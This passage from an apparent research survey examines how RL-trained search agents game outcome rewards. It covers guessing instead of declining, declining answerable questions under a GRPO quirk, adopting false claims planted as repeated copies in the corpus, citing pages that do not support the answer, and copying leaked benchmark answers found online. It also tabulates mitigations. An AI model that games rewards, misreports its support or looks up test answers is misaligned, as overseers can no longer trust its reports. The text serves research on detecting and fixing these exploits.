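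GRPO's usual formula cancels the effect of λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, in groups where no attempt answers correctly. The formula divides by the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to λ. If two of eight attempts decline and six are wrong, each decline gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, whether λ is 0.1 or 10. Agents trained this way began to decline 61% to 79% of questions that did have answers. Yang and colleagues fixed this by leaving out the division.

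The untrained model wasn't very good at recognizing when evidence was missing, so the fall from 47% is a smaller loss than it sounds. All the models tested declined to answer only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available.

Search agents also trust repeated claims too much. Yang and colleagues added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to the collection and left the true evidence in place. Across the agents they tested, 58% to 73% of previously correct answers changed to the false one. The copies filled the top search results, and agents stopped searching as soon as a passage stated an answer. Search-R1's agent went from 2.5 searches per question to 1.9. When agents still reached the true evidence, they adopted the false claim in 25% to 34% of cases, compared with 70% to 85% when they didn't.

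Training on ordinary questions doesn't protect an agent from false pages, because the first page that states an answer is usually right. Yang and colleagues therefore added false copies to the training environment, along with true copies in the same wording so that the agent couldn't recognise the false ones by style. They also prepared the agent with recordings of a larger model that had been told which articles held the evidence and searched past the copies to reach it. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the table separates the effect of these recordings from that of the new reward.

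| Training | Adopts a false claim with eight copies | Declines when evidence is missing | Correct when it answers ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 49.2% | 41.1% |
| Exact-match reward | 67.7% | 1.4% | 37.2% |
| Reward with penalty, no recordings | 69.4% | 32.5% | 42.4% |
| Recordings only | 47.2% | 33.1% | 47.0% |
| Recordings, then reward with penalty | 28.9% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

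The new reward alone restored much of the agent's willingness to decline but did not reduce its adoption of false claims. Because an agent that never searches past the copies is never rewarded for doing so, it first had to learn this behaviour from recordings. TrustRAG, a filter that groups similar passages and discards suspicious ones, reduced the untrained agent's adoption of false claims from 58.8% to 22.8%. It was much less effective against three copies, leaving adoption at 41.7%, probably because a small group of similar passages is harder to spot.

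Unsupported citations are a simpler case. An outcome reward doesn't depend on citations, so an agent loses nothing by adding irrelevant ones. One BrowseComp question asks for the nationality of a journalist whom a spy helped with research for a novel. After 37 rounds, Zhang and colleagues' outcome-trained agent gave up on finding the spy, named a well-known American journalist, and cited a page showing that he was American. The correct answer was Australian. The rubric-trained agent took 54 rounds and identified both the spy and the journalist.

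The wider figures are consistent with this. On the BrowseComp questions that all three agents solved, the fine-tuned agent's cited pages failed to support 22% of the criteria for which it had named everything. The share was 29% after outcome-reward training and 20% after rubric training. Making the questions harder would not increase the agent's incentive to cite the right page.

Finally, an agent can find the question online, together with its answer. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI developers, found that search agents did this on about 3% of the questions it examined. The unintended routes that Anthropic found when it rechecked its BrowseComp results are a related problem. Long, unusual questions are not protected, because their wording makes any page that has copied them easy to find. Deng and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, when they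 tested their agents. Agents trained on the live web with published questions could also copy the answers, and an outcome reward would reinforce the copying.

The table shows how the three things a builder can change affect each exploit. The "no direct effect" entries are based on how each exploit works, not on experiments.

| Exploit | Questions | Reward | Search environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | Closed-book filter, obscure or recent facts | Bonus when the answer depends on retrieved text | Invented facts in a private collection |
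| Ignoring most of the clues | Blur or replace revealing clues | Credit for each documented clue | No direct effect |
| Finding all the evidence in one search | Spread facts over several pages, use derived facts | No direct effect | Remove the page that gives everything away |
| Earning reward when the evidence is missing | Remove the affected questions | Penalty for wrong answers, which deters only unlikely guesses | Add the missing documents |
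| Guessing instead of declining | Add unanswerable questions with "decline" as the key | Penalty for wrong answers | Delete the evidence for those questions |
| Trusting repeated false claims | No direct effect | Little effect without recordings to imitate | Train among false copies, filter similar passages |
| Citing pages that don't support the answer | No direct effect | Check each citation | No direct effect |
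| Copying a leaked answer | Keep questions unpublished | No direct effect | Block sites that host the answers |
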